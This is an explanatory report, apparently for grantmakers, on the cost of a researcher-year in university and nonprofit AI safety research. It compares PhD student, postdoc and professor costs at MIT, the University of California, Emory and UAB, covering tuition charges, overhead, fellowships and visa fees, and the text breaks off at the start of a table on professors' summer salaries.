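# What a researcher-year costs in university and nonprofit AI safety research

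## What is being counted in the cost of a researcher-year?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is experimental. Researchers look inside a model to learn how it arrives at its answers (interpretability), test whether it misbehaves when it has the chance, or build safeguards meant to work even if it does misbehave (control). Universities and independent nonprofits do this work outside the AI companies, and both rely heavily on grants. A simple common unit for comparing what a grant buys in the two places is the researcher-year, meaning one person employed or enrolled for twelve months to do research, with no adjustment for hours, skill or seniority.

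Pay is the most visible part of a researcher-year's cost, and it varies widely. The University of California's *Understanding Graduate Student Employee Total Compensation* gives a worked example for 2025–26 in which a student researcher at the Irvine campus earns $52,212. A nonprofit that competes with AI companies for staff may pay a researcher $300,000 or more. Neither figure is the full cost of a year of research, which also includes the student's tuition, both people's health insurance, the building and the computers. The $52,212 is also nominally the wage for a half-time job. Under plausible assumptions, the nonprofit researcher costs anywhere from less than twice to six times as much as the student.

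### Who does the work, and who pays them

A PhD student's stipend may be a fellowship allowance or a wage for teaching or research. At the University of California, campus budgets cover wage rises for teaching assistants, while most student researchers' wages come out of grants. The university's agreement with its graduate workers' union, UAW 4811's *Academic Student Employee (ASE) Contract*, took effect in March 2026. It sets half-time research pay at $3,174 to $4,480 a month from October 2026, or $38,088 to $53,760 over twelve months.

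A postdoc has a PhD and typically works full time on a fixed-term contract in one professor's group. The contract can be longer than the funder planned for. According to UC Davis's *Contract FAQ* (2026), a first postdoc appointment at the University of California must run for two years, though the university can end it after one with 30 days' notice.

Professors are an exception because the university pays most of their salary and expects them to teach and do administrative work as well as research. A grant typically covers a small part of the year, such as a month or two of summer pay or some relief from teaching, so funders rarely pay for a full year of a professor's research.

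Nonprofits employ research scientists, who choose questions and design experiments, and research engineers, who write the software and run the models. The two jobs overlap a lot. Both are full-time employees paid from the organisation's grants and donations. As an indication of market pay, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs grant rounds, was advertising software engineering jobs at $250,000–350,000 in late 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

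The same bulletin, a running digest based partly on best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the largest funder in the field, at about $409 million in 2025. One Coefficient Giving grant gives the nonprofit Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, gave about $10 million to AI safety in 2025. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university-led projects about $1.5 million each for one year. These funders cover different costs, so the price of the same student can depend on who is paying.

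### From pay to full cost

On top of salary, employers pay for fringe benefits such as payroll taxes, health insurance and pension contributions, which they budget as a percentage of salary. The percentage tends to be lower for students than for staff, partly because students get fewer benefits.

The cost of a student also includes tuition remission, which is tuition that the university charges, in whole or in part, to a grant or to itself instead of to the student. At the University of California it was worth $13,140 in 2025–26, plus $15,102 for students from outside the state. Grants often cover this charge. UC Santa Cruz's *Hiring a Graduate Student Researcher*, written before student researchers had a union contract, tells faculty that whichever fund pays the salary also pays the fees, and the tuition too if the student is a non-resident.

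Pay, benefits and tuition are direct costs, which an accountant can assign to one project. Indirect costs, or overhead, are shared across projects. MIT (2026) includes in them the costs of running research buildings, storing data, maintaining administrative systems and complying with federal rules. MIT counts 71 cents of each federal research dollar spent on its campus in fiscal year 2025 as direct costs and 29 cents as indirect. Universities recover indirect costs by adding a percentage to direct costs. For federal grants, however, the percentage applies only to "modified total direct costs", which exclude tuition remission and some other items.

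Computing can be a direct cost or part of overhead. Renting cloud processors for one project is a direct cost, but some or all of the cost of using a shared campus cluster may be included in overhead, where it is easy to miss.

The example below adds up the cost lines for two people. All the numbers are invented, and both people have the same computing cost only to keep the example simple.

| | PhD student | Nonprofit scientist |
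|---|---|---|
| Pay | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Fringe benefits (10% and 20% of pay) | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Tuition remission | $20,000 | none |
| Computing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Direct costs | $85,000 | $370,000 |
| Indirect costs | $39,000 | $74,000 |
| Cost to the funder | $124,000 | $444,000 |

The student's indirect costs are 60% of the $65,000 in direct costs other than tuition. Applying the rate to tuition as well would add $12,000. The nonprofit charges 20% on all direct costs. The student therefore costs about 2.5 times the stipend, and the scientist about 1.5 times the salary. As a result, the scientist costs 3.6 times as much as the student, although the salary is six times the stipend.

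### Cost to whom, and of which researcher?

The bottom line of that table is the cost to the funder, meaning the amount a grant is charged for one researcher-year. Total cost is everything spent on that year, whoever pays. The two differ whenever a funder declines to pay some line in full, which is fairly common. For example, a Foresight call for AI safety proposals, listed in Manifund's digest, capped overhead at 10%.

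Suppose a foundation with a 10% cap funds the student above and the university waives the tuition. The foundation pays $65,000 plus $6,500, or $71,500. A junior researcher at a small nonprofit would cost $95,000 in total, and the foundation would pay all of it. The student therefore costs the foundation $23,500 less, even though the student's total cost is still $124,000, which is $29,000 more than the researcher's.

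Part of the missing $52,500 may not be actual spending, since a university's list price for tuition need not match what it spends on one more doctoral student. The ranking still flips if the university spends more than $23,500 of it. MIT, which has an interest in the matter, argues that indirect costs remain when nobody reimburses them, and put pressure on tuition or on the research itself.

Which figure a funder should use depends on what the university would otherwise have done with the money. If it would have gone to an unrelated department, a funder who cares only about AI safety can reasonably treat it as free. If it would have supported another safety student, total cost is the better guide.

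The cost of a researcher-year can also mean either the average or the marginal cost. Average cost is total spending divided by the number of researchers, while marginal cost is the extra spending caused by adding one more. An organization with a lower average cost can have a higher marginal cost. Suppose two nonprofits have ten researchers each. The first spends $5 million a year, an average of $500,000, but it has empty desks and managers with time to spare, so an eleventh researcher would add only $380,000. The second spends $4 million a year, an average of $400,000, but its office is full and its only manager is stretched, so an eleventh researcher would require a new lease and a second manager, adding $550,000.

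A funder that supports most of an organisation's budget for years should care mainly about average cost, because it will eventually pay for leases and managers too. A funder that adds one student to an established lab is paying the marginal cost.

The University of California's figures give a real example of this. A non-resident student researcher with dependents at Santa Barbara, working 10 hours a week, earned $20,868 in 2025–26, but the total, including tuition, fees, insurance and childcare, came to $74,101. Full in-state tuition remission starts at 10 hours a week, as UAW 4811's *Your Rights as an ASE/GSR at UC* explains, and does not increase with more hours. Doubling the student's hours would therefore add $20,868 in wages and little else. The first 520 hours of the year cost about $142 each, and the next 520 would cost about $40 each.

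### How many hours are in a student's year?

The last example relies on the assumption that contracted hours equal research hours. For PhD students, this is usually wrong, and the error is large.

The University of California limits graduate student jobs to 10 or 20 hours a week. According to UC Santa Cruz, working more than 20 hours generally slows students' academic progress. However, UC Davis allows up to 30 hours in term with special permission, and UC Santa Cruz's *GSR Appointment Information and Policy* lets students work full time from July to September. A student who does so averages 25 paid hours a week over the year. Still, the standard appointment is half-time, and the Irvine student's $52,212 is half of a full-time rate of $104,424.

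This limit does not cover work on the thesis. Article 38B of the union contract ties a student researcher's paid workload to the appointment percentage, but it does not limit the academic effort a degree requires, and it allows for the two to be separate. In a March letter to campus leaders, the University of California (2026) stressed that student status and employment had to stay distinct, and that matters such as satisfactory progress and dissertation requirements are outside the union's remit.

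The distinction is much harder to draw in the lab, because the paid project and the thesis are often the same experiments. Faculty at UC Davis have asked how to separate the two kinds of effort "when it is all the same research". They are told that they don't need to separate the effort itself, but should put academic expectations and job milestones in different documents.

This ambiguity has already affected pay. Royer (2024), in *UC graduate student researchers secure increases in employment rates, wages*, reported on a year-long dispute in which the union accused the university of manipulating appointment percentages to hold down pay. The union said the settlement would raise nearly 4,000 student researchers to half time, with raises of up to $10,000 a year. The university disputed this and said it had agreed only to raise some appointments for the spring term. Raising a student's appointment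 from, say, 40% to 50% increases the charge to the grant, but the student may well work the same hours on the same experiments as before.

PhD students in the United Kingdom work an average of 47 hours a week, three fewer than the average academic, according to *New report suggests PhD students work 50% more than undergraduates* (Hewitt, 2020). This is at best a rough guide for American students in AI, because it covers all fields and because doctoral students in the United States usually spend a good part of their first year or two on courses, which are academic effort but not research.

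The choice of hours matters a great deal for the comparison. Take the invented student at $124,000:

| How the student's year is counted | Hours a year | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours only, 20 a week | 1,040 | $119 |
| One full-time job, 40 a week | 2,080 | $60 |
| The British average, 47 a week | 2,444 | $51 |

If only paid hours count, the student is half a researcher-year rather than a whole one, which doubles the hourly cost. A full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning one full-time job or part-time jobs that add up to one, would then cost $248,000 in student labour. The nonprofit scientist, at $444,000, would be 1.8 times as expensive as the student, down from 3.6 times. No realistic change to the fringe rate or the computing budget in the earlier table would affect the result this much.

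If the student's unpaid evenings count, though, the scientist's must count too. The scientist's $444,000 is $213 an hour for a 40-hour week, but salaried researchers at nonprofits may also work longer weeks. If both work 47 hours a week, the ratio returns to 3.6.

When a student's thesis is the funded project, counting a whole researcher-year (less the time spent on courses) seems more accurate than counting half of one. The funder wants the thesis research, and without the grant the student might have written about something else. The case for counting half is strongest when the thesis is on a different topic. Guidance for faculty at UC Riverside gives the hypothetical example of a student who works on a grant but has no academic interest in the project. A funder paying for that student gets 20 hours of work a week, and the rest of the student's effort goes into other research.

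## What does a PhD student cost for a year?

In 2026–27, a PhD student doing research for the full year costs a professor's grant about $83,000 at MIT, between $63,000 and $94,000 at the University of California, Berkeley, and about $51,000 in the engineering school of the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB). MIT and Berkeley have AI safety groups, while UAB is an example of a much cheaper university. These figures cover pay plus whatever tuition, fees and health insurance the university charges to the grant, but not computing, travel or indirect costs.

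Pay is roughly half to two-thirds of each total, and most of the rest is tuition. The tuition a grant pays depends little on the university's list price.

### From list price to the charge on the grant

With tuition remission, the university covers any part of the list price that it doesn't charge to the professor's grant, either by moving money between its budgets or by collecting less tuition.

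Emory University's *2026–2027 PhD Funding Rates for Faculty Planning* puts a year's tuition at $74,700, but a professor who supports a student from a research grant pays only $12,479 of that. The graduate school covers the other $62,221. The student pays about $1,500 in fees.

MIT passes more tuition on to grants. Its *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) sets tuition at $33,360 for each of the fall and spring terms and $23,055 for the summer, or $89,775 for the year. A grant pays 45% of the fall and spring tuition. If the student works only on a thesis in the summer, the grant pays nothing for that term, so it pays $30,024 for the year.

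The two public universities have much lower list prices for state residents, but they generally charge grants the full price. The University of California's *2026-27 Tuition and Fee Levels* (2025) lists graduate tuition at $13,722. UAB's *Proposal Budget Resources* (2026), a budgeting guide for engineering faculty, gives a figure of $17,442, based on nine credit hours in each of three terms at $646 an hour.

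| | List tuition for the year | Charged to a grant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | $89,775 | $30,024 | 33% |
| Emory | $74,700 | $12,479 | 17% |
| UAB (in-state rate) | $17,442 | $17,442 | 100% |
| University of California (resident) | $13,722 | $13,722 | 100% |

Emory's list price for tuition is more than five times California's, but Emory charges grants slightly less. Emory also projects that its list price will rise by 8% between 2026–27 and 2030–31, while its charge to grants will rise by 23%. A funder planning several years ahead should therefore ask for the projected charge to grants rather than the list price.

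Some funders refuse to pay tuition, but the university usually still charges it. Emory requires the professor to name another account to pay it from. UCLA suggests moving the cost to unrestricted funds, and UC Santa Barbara's *Fee Remission* policy lets professors ask the research office for contingency money, but only in rare cases. So the professor may end up paying with flexible money that could otherwise have gone to computing or travel.

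### One student at MIT

Doctoral research assistants at MIT probably earned $51,226 a year in 2025–26. MIT's *FAQ* on stipends lists that amount for doctoral students on fellowships, and master's-level students appear to have earned the same as fellows and as research assistants. A new union contract raises doctoral research assistants' pay by 3.5% in 2026, to about $53,019.

MIT pays 55% of a research assistant's tuition and the professor's grant covers the other 45%, according to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ* (2026). MIT's central budget also covers summer tuition for students working on a thesis. MIT also pays the $5,148 health insurance premium for graduate students with full-year research appointments.

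| MIT research assistant, 2026–27 | List cost | Paid by the grant | Paid by MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, 12 months | $53,019 | $53,019 | none |
| Tuition, fall and spring | $66,720 | $30,024 | $36,696 |
| Tuition, summer | $23,055 | none | $23,055 |
| Health insurance | $5,148 | none | $5,148 |
| Total | $147,942 | $83,043 | $64,899 |

The table leaves out a student life fee of $210 a term. Most of MIT's $64,899 is tuition that MIT charges itself, so the figure probably overstates what MIT spends on the student.

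One of MIT's own programs, Harvard-MIT Health Sciences and Technology, budgets in the same way. *HST Off-Campus PhD student RA Costs for 2024-2025* (2024) lists the charge to a professor as 45% of two terms' tuition ($27,896) plus twelve months of pay ($52,093), with no line for summer tuition or insurance. The total, two years earlier, was $79,989 before overhead. The program's pay in 2024–25 was higher than MIT's basic doctoral rate for 2025–26, so $83,043 is best treated as a minimum. MIT's pay range extends 15% above the basic rate, and a student at the top of it would cost a grant about $91,000.

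The 45% share also depends on how the money reaches MIT. Professors get the subsidy on research grants and on gifts they bring in themselves, but programs run by MIT or one of its schools have to budget full tuition, even when a gift pays for them. A foundation therefore pays $83,043 for this student if it gives to a professor, but could pay $119,739 if it gives to an MIT-wide AI program. MIT's deans can ask the provost for exceptions, and a donor facing the higher price should probably ask a dean to request one.

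The free summer applies only to students who register for thesis work alone. MIT charges students who also take other subjects by the unit, up to the full summer price (MIT, 2026), so a first-year student may cost more than the table suggests. The last year can cost less. If a student who was already working on the thesis finishes it in about the first two weeks of a term, MIT charges as little as $5,554 in tuition for that term, instead of $33,360.

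### One student at Berkeley

Berkeley uses the University of California's systemwide pay scale, *Table 22 Student Titles Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale*, which has six pay points from October 2026. The table below shows the lowest and highest. It uses 2026–27 rates for pay, tuition and the student services fee, but the University of California's 2025–26 figures for Berkeley's campus fees and insurance.

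| Berkeley student researcher, half time | Lowest pay point | Highest pay point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, 12 months | $38,088 | $53,760 |
| Tuition | $13,722 | $13,722 |
| Student services fee | $1,344 | $1,344 |
| Campus fees | $2,484 | $2,484 |
| Health insurance | $7,848 | $7,848 |
| Total, California resident | $63,486 | $79,158 |
| Out-of-state tuition | $15,102 | $15,102 |
| Total, out-of-state student | $78,588 | $94,260 |

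These totals assume that Berkeley charges grants for everything, as UC Santa Cruz does. According to UC Santa Cruz's 2024–25 cost sheet, *Graduate Student Researcher (GSR) Fees, Health Insurance, Non-Resident Tuition, & Salaries*, grants pay all of a student's tuition, fees and insurance if the student's research jobs add up to at least quarter time and the student has no other university job. Below quarter time, grants pay none of these charges. If two grants fund the same student, they split the charges in proportion.

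The real cost could be somewhat higher than the table shows. Payroll-based benefits would add at most $2,700 at the rates Santa Cruz charged, which were 1.7% of student pay on federal funds and 5.02% on other funds. Insurance has probably become more expensive since 2025–26. Working full time instead of half time for three months in the summer would add $9,522 at the lowest pay point and $13,440 at the highest.

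Out-of-state tuition is a large cost, but it is usually temporary. The University of California stops charging it once a PhD student "advances to candidacy", which means completing the preliminary requirements and having only the dissertation left. At Santa Cruz, the charge returns after three years.

If a student from abroad advances to candidacy after two years and finishes in five, grants would pay out-of-state tuition twice, for a total of $30,204, or about $6,000 per year of the degree. If the student advances after three years and takes seven, grants would pay it four times under Santa Cruz's rule, or about $8,600 per year of the degree. Some campuses also cover part of the charge in the early years. In 2014–15, Santa Cruz started a program in which its graduate division pays 75% of out-of-state tuition in a student's first year on research funding, which would leave $3,776 for the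 grant. It planned to extend the program to the second and third years.

A funder with money for only a year or two has some reason to prefer students who have already advanced to candidacy. After advancing, an out-of-state student costs 16% to 19% less at the same pay and has usually finished taking courses, so more of the year goes to research. But a student at that stage may already have a thesis topic that isn't the funder's.

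Whether a PhD student costs more at Berkeley or MIT depends on the student. An MIT student at the basic rate costs a grant more than any California resident at Berkeley. But a newly arrived out-of-state student on Berkeley's highest pay point would cost $11,000 more than the MIT student. Such students are probably uncommon, since students tend to move up the pay scale with experience and new students have little of it.

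### The University of California's $102,943 student

The University of California has published much higher totals than these. Its example of an Irvine student researcher comes to $102,943 for 2025–26. The arithmetic is correct, but the document also sets out the university's pay proposals to the union, so the university had an obvious interest in showing that its students' compensation was generous.

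The student in the example is on the highest of the six pay points, pays out-of-state tuition and has dependents. In fact, all three of the document's examples are of students with dependents. For the Irvine student, that adds $6,624 in family health insurance and $5,600 in childcare, which most PhD students are unlikely to use. Removing the special features one at a time gives a better idea of the range:

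| Irvine student researcher, half time, 2025–26 | Total |
|---|---|
| As published | $102,943 |
| Without dependents | $90,719 |
| Also without out-of-state tuition | $75,617 |
| Also on the lowest pay point | $59,353 |

The published total is 73% higher than the last line, for the same job at the same campus. A realistic budget is something like $60,000 to $76,000 for a California resident or a student past candidacy, plus $15,102 for an out-of-state student in the early years. Budgeting $103,000 for every student would be a mistake, but a funder can't rule out that cost, since a grant may well support an experienced student with a family.

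For 2026–27, UC Irvine (2025) lists health insurance at $7,772, up from $6,847. With the new pay scale and tuition, a resident without dependents on the highest pay point would cost about $78,700, 4% more than in 2025–26.

The Santa Barbara example has a different problem. Its $74,101 total for a quarter-time student includes $13,714 in benefits for dependents, without which the total is $60,387. It also includes campus fees and out-of-state tuition, but under Santa Barbara's rules, a student working 25% to 34% of full time gets only partial remission, which covers in-state tuition, the student services fee and health insurance. Full remission starts at 35%, a threshold that also appears in UC Santa Barbara's *Quarterly Fees & Fee Remission Schedule* for 2025–26. If partial remission excludes both campus fees and out-of-state tuition, as it seems to, the student without dependents costs a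 grant $43,895.

This also weakens the earlier conclusion that doubling such a student's hours adds only wages. Going from quarter time to half time would trigger full remission, which could add $16,492 in tuition and fees to the $20,868 in wages. The second 520 hours would then cost about $72 each instead of $40. That is still less than the first 520, which would cost about $111 each with the dependents' benefits included.

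### Cheaper universities

UAB budgets $50,588 for a full-time engineering PhD student in 2026–27. The total includes a $30,000 minimum stipend and $20,588 in tuition and health insurance, with no separate fringe benefits. Eight students at UAB would cost a funder slightly less than five at MIT.

The UAB student costs $32,455 less than the MIT student, mostly because the stipend is $23,019 lower. Tuition and insurance charges vary less than one might expect. Michigan State University charges $21,466 a year for an engineering assistant's tuition and insurance, which is close to UAB's figure and only about $4,000 less than Berkeley's for a California resident.

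Other universities have minimums in the same range as UAB's. Georgia Tech's minimum for doctoral assistants is $2,291 a month in 2026–27, or $27,492 over twelve months. A first union contract at the University of Maine raised the nine-month doctoral stipend for 20 hours of work a week from $20,000 to $23,500 in July 2026.

These figures are mostly minimums, and competition may push the actual price higher. A student qualified for AI safety research may also have an offer from a university that pays $53,000, so a professor at a cheaper university might need to pay well above $30,000 to recruit them. Lower living costs in Birmingham than in Boston or the San Francisco Bay Area make a smaller stipend easier to accept, but it is hard to say how much of the gap they explain. Funding a student at a cheaper university also saves money only if someone there can supervise the work.

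### How fast the costs rise

A funder who supports a PhD student often commits to several years, during which the cost will rise. The University of California reports that its minimum pay for student researchers has increased by about 63% since 2022. Taken at face value, this suggests that budgets from a few years ago are too low, and that next year's might be as well.

The university's general raises for student researchers over this period were 7.5%, 6.4%, 6.4% and 4%, which compound to 27%. The rest of the 63% increase in the minimum came from abolishing the lowest pay points. Students already well above the minimum got only the general raises, plus any move up the scale. The extra increase is a one-off unless the university abolishes another pay point.

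More recent pay scales support this. The University of California's lowest full-time rate rises from $64,990 in October 2023 to $76,176 in October 2026, an increase of 17%, or a little over 5% a year. In the latest round, the lowest pay point rises by 6% and the highest by 3%.

A student's pay can rise faster than the scale because the university also moves students up it as they gain experience. Each step adds 6% to 8%. A student who moves from the lowest point in 2025–26 to the second in October 2026 gets a 12% raise. A budget for a named student should therefore include a step or two as well as the annual raise.

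At MIT, the increases are smaller and easier to predict. The graduate workers' first contract set raises of 5.4% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024 and 3.25% in 2025 (MIT GSU, *Article 21. Compensation*). The second contract, negotiated in autumn 2026, adds 3.5% for 2026, with back pay, and 3.25% in each of 2027 and 2028. The union had asked for 10% in the first year. It authorized a strike for November 12 but reached a tentative agreement first, which members then approved (Okoli 2026, *MIT/Harvard strike scorecard*).

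With those raises, the MIT student's basic pay goes from $53,019 in 2026–27 to about $54,700 the next year and $56,500 the year after. Tuition has been rising slightly faster. It went up 3.7% for 2026–27, from $32,155 a term in 2025–26 (MIT, 2025). If pay and tuition both continue to rise at these rates, and MIT keeps charging grants 45% of fall and spring tuition, five years of one student would cost a grant about $445,000 in direct costs, compared with $415,000 if the first year's cost is multiplied by five. The 45% share is less certain than the raises, because MIT plans to re-evaluate its new way of funding the subsidy at the end of fiscal year 2028.

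Stanford's union contract similarly raised the minimum stipend by 6.78% in its first year, then 4.25%, then 3.75% in 2026, or about 15% overall, according to The Stanford Daily's *Graduate workers union ratifies contract*. Stanford also guaranteed students twelve months of funding a year for their first five years.

Harvard is harder to budget for, because its student workers were still on strike without a contract in late November 2026, and higher pay and benefits were among the union's main demands. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Graduate Student Union to Strike for Second Time This Year* (2026) notes that an earlier strike that year lasted 40 days, or 11% of a year. Research assistants were among those expected to join the second strike, so a funder faces lost research time as well as an uncertain price.

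Health insurance costs are rising faster than pay or tuition. MIT raised its student premium by 12.6% for 2026–27, explaining that claims had been growing about twice as fast as premiums and that it could no longer cover the shortfall. UC Irvine's premium went up by 13.5%. At UC Santa Cruz, insurance rose by 32% between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 cost sheets, while tuition and fees rose by 8%. The grant that funds a full-year research assistant pays for insurance at the University of California but not at MIT. If Berkeley's premium rises by 13% a year, it will go from $7,848 in 2025–26 to about $12,800 in 2029–30, close to the university's current tuition.

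### Paying for a student through a fellowship

A funder can also support a student through a fellowship instead of a job on a professor's project. Some AI safety funders, including the Future of Life Institute, have offered PhD fellowships. A fellowship may give the student more freedom to choose a topic and change supervisor, but it can cost a good deal more than a research assistantship for the same person.

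MIT is the clearest case. Its doctoral fellowship stipend for 2026–27 is $52,764, nearly the same as a research assistant's pay. But the Health Sciences and Technology budget notes that the 55% tuition subsidy applies only to research assistants, so a fellowship that covers everything has to pay full tuition. It would typically cover the insurance premium too:

| MIT doctoral student, 2026–27 | Research assistant | Full fellowship |
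|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $53,019 | $52,764 |
| Tuition, fall and spring | $30,024 | $66,720 |
| Health insurance | none | $5,148 |
| Cost to the funder before indirect costs | $83,043 | $124,632 |

The fellowship costs 50% more, assuming MIT still covers summer tuition. Indirect costs could narrow or reverse that difference, depending on what the funder agrees to pay on each type of award.

The same fellowship would leave the professor much less to pay at Emory. Once a fellowship's tuition allowance there exceeds the $12,479 that a grant would pay, the professor owes nothing and the graduate school covers the rest of the $74,700. An extra $10,000 of tuition allowance beyond that mostly saves Emory money. At MIT, each extra dollar reduces a bill that someone else would otherwise pay in full.

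A fellowship that offers the same fixed sum everywhere therefore covers much more of a student's cost at some universities than at others. If a foundation offered $80,000 a year for all costs, that would cover a Berkeley student past candidacy, even one paid at the top of the research scale. At MIT it would fall $44,632 short, and the student would need a department or professor to make up the difference. A fellowship that pays a fixed stipend plus whatever tuition the university charges would avoid this problem for students, but the foundation would pay far more for some fellows than others, and universities would have less reason to offer discounts.

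A student's pay and hours can also depend on whether they have a fellowship. MIT's union contract doesn't cover students on fellowships, and MIT gave fellows a 3% raise for 2026–27, while research assistants got 3.5%. A student funded half by each receives the two raises in proportion. The University of California normally requires half-time appointments for its teaching assistants, but UC Riverside (2026) told its faculty that a side letter to the 2026 contract makes an exception when a fellowship limits the student to fewer hours.

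A research assistantship is therefore the cheaper way to pay the student's direct costs if a foundation has already chosen a professor and a project at MIT. The extra $41,589 for a fellowship makes more sense when the foundation is mainly backing the student and wants the support to continue if the supervisor or topic changes.

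## What do a postdoc and a professor cost for a year?

In 2026–27, a postdoc in AI at a leading university costs a grant roughly $100,000 to $127,000 in pay and benefits, compared with about $83,000 for a PhD student at MIT. A professor usually costs a grant less than a postdoc does, because the grant pays for only part of the professor's summer. Two summer months of a typical full professor of computer science cost about $58,000, but a whole year would cost about $346,000. These figures exclude indirect costs.

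### What universities pay postdocs

The closest thing to a national pay scale for postdocs comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The scale in NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends, Tuition/Fees* (2026) starts at $63,480 for new PhDs and reaches $77,076 after seven years. It formally covers only people on certain NIH training grants and fellowships, but in practice it is a benchmark for other postdocs too. Colorado State University's *Budgeting Postdoctoral Salaries in Grant Proposals* recommends using it whoever the funder is.

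Leading universities pay more, especially in AI. Stanford's *Funding Guidelines* set a minimum of $79,056 for new postdocs from September 2026, and only 2.5% more for those with five years' experience. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, gives an expected salary of $100,000 in *Postdoctoral AI Researchers*, an advert for jobs starting in October 2026. Universities also compete on research support. Princeton Language and Intelligence's *AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows* offers yearly research money and access to a cluster of 300 H100s, Nvidia processors for AI work.

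Some universities pay less than the NIH scale. Virginia Tech raised its minimum for new hires to $51,000 in July 2026, according to its *Increase to minimum postdoctoral associate salary*.

Two European adverts specifically for AI safety postdocs show a similar spread. King's College London's *Postdoctoral Research Associate/Fellow Technical AI Safety* (2026), funded by an Open Philanthropy grant, offered £45,031 to £63,350 (about $59,000 to $82,000). EPFL (2025), a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, offered about CHF 88,000 ($110,000) to start. These conversions assume $1.30 to the pound and $1.25 to the franc.

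The typical salary of an American computer science postdoc is less clear. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* gives a 2025 median of $66,504, or $76,000 in computer science departments at private universities, but describes these as nine-month salaries. If they were, the overall median would be $88,672 over twelve months, and even the 10th percentile would be $71,449, well above the NIH entry level. So many departments probably reported twelve-month pay, in which case Harvard's $100,000 is far above the 90th percentile of $79,466.

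### Why a postdoc can cost little more than a student

A postdoc's salary is much higher than a student's stipend, but the university charges no tuition. It does charge the fringe rate for regular employees. MIT's *FY27 Provisional Employee Benefit (EB) and Vacation Accrual (VA) Rates* lists this rate as 27.2% of salary on campus from July 2026, though it could change once MIT and the government finish negotiating. UAB budgets 26.3%.

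The table compares a student and a postdoc at each university. The MIT postdoc's $80,000 salary is an assumption, based on its closeness to Stanford's minimum. The UAB salary is that university's own minimum.

| 2026–27 | MIT student | MIT postdoc | UAB student | UAB postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $53,019 | $80,000 | $30,000 | $56,400 |
| Fringe benefits | none | $21,760 | none | $14,833 |
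| Tuition and health insurance | $30,024 | none | $20,588 | none |
| Cost to the grant before indirect costs | $83,043 | $101,760 | $50,588 | $71,233 |

The MIT postdoc earns 51% more than the student but costs the grant only 23% more. At UAB, the postdoc earns 88% more and costs 41% more. The gap at MIT depends heavily on the assumed salary. If MIT had to match Harvard's $100,000, the postdoc would cost $127,200, or 53% more than the student. At a salary of $65,285, the two would cost the same. MIT also has a 9.9% charge for vacation accrual. If it applies to postdocs, it would add $7,920 to the postdoc's cost in the table.

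For that extra money, the funder gets a full-time employee who has finished taking courses and already knows how to do research. The funder can also stop after a year or two, whereas a PhD student may need support for five. But an MIT student whose fellowship covers full tuition costs $124,632, well above the postdoc in the table. Indirect costs make the postdoc relatively more expensive, since the federal rate applies to all of the postdoc's pay but not to the student's tuition.

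NIH caps what it will pay for a student assistant's whole compensation package at its entry-level postdoc stipend, $63,480. *Cost of a PhD graduate student in the SoM FY’27*, a budget from Oregon Health & Science University's medical school, lists $57,678, which is under the cap because the school charges grants only a fraction of tuition. The MIT student would exceed the cap by $19,563, which someone else would have to pay. The cap matters little for most AI safety work, since other funders needn't follow NIH's rule.

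Fellowships are also less of a problem for postdocs than for students. An NIH fellowship for a new postdoc at a university pays a $63,480 stipend plus a $12,400 allowance that includes health insurance, totaling $75,880. Employing that postdoc at MIT for the same pay would cost $80,747. A postdoc on a fellowship may lose some employee benefits, such as pension contributions, but unlike a student has no tuition subsidy to lose.

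Postdoc pay rises fairly predictably. Stanford advises departments to budget for raises of 4.5% a year, although its minimum for new postdocs has risen by 3% to 3.5% in each of the last three years. A postdoc who started on the minimum in September 2025 and stayed for a second year got a 4% raise, because pay on the scale also rises with experience.

### Visa fees for foreign hires

As of late September 2026, universities, nonprofits and other employers did not have to pay the $100,000 fee on new petitions under the H-1B program, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. The Trump administration introduced the fee in September 2025. It applied mainly to petitions for people outside the United States, and it did not exempt universities as a group. A federal court in Massachusetts struck it down on June 8, 2026, and on July 24 an appeals court refused to reinstate it while the government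 appeals (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *$100K H-1B Fee No Longer in Effect at This Time*, 2026). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*, the ruling frees all employers nationwide from the fee.

The fee could still come back. The president has extended it to September 2027, and Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027*, updated in September 2026, says the appeal will probably run into 2027. A different federal court ruled that the fee was lawful, and that case is also on appeal, according to Littler's *Appellate Court Pauses $100,000 H-1B Fee Policy*. If the fee returned, the first-year cost of an MIT postdoc hired from abroad would roughly double to $201,760. Spread over a two-year appointment, the fee would add $50,000 a year. The university could usually avoid the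 fee by hiring someone already in the country on another visa.

The government has proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which is less of a threat to universities. It would apply only to petitions that count towards the annual cap on H-1B visas, and McKenzie (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*, reports that universities and nonprofit research organizations would be exempt. However, *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*, the announcement from the immigration agency USCIS, refers to "certain" nonprofit research organizations. A safety nonprofit that does mostly policy or training might not qualify, so it may want to check before making an offer. AI companies would have to pay, which would give universities and qualifying nonprofits a small advantage in hiring foreign researchers.

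Many foreign postdocs come on exchange visas instead, and neither fee applies to those visas. A plan to limit stays to four years, which McKenzie says the government finalized in summer 2026, may matter more to them and to foreign PhD students. Since a PhD often takes longer than four years, a funder should allow for delays when a student's permission to stay runs out.

### Professors' summer salary

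American professors typically have nine-month salaries. A professor on $180,000 earns $20,000 for each month of the academic year. The university may spread the payments over twelve months, but it isn't paying for work in the summer. A grant can pay for summer research at the same monthly rate, or $40,000 for two months.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* has the association's latest figures, for salaries in effect in July 2025. The table adds fringe benefits at MIT's rate of 27.2%. The full-year column multiplies the nine-month salary by 12/9.

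| Computer science and related departments | Median nine-month salary | Two summer months with benefits | Twelve months with benefits |
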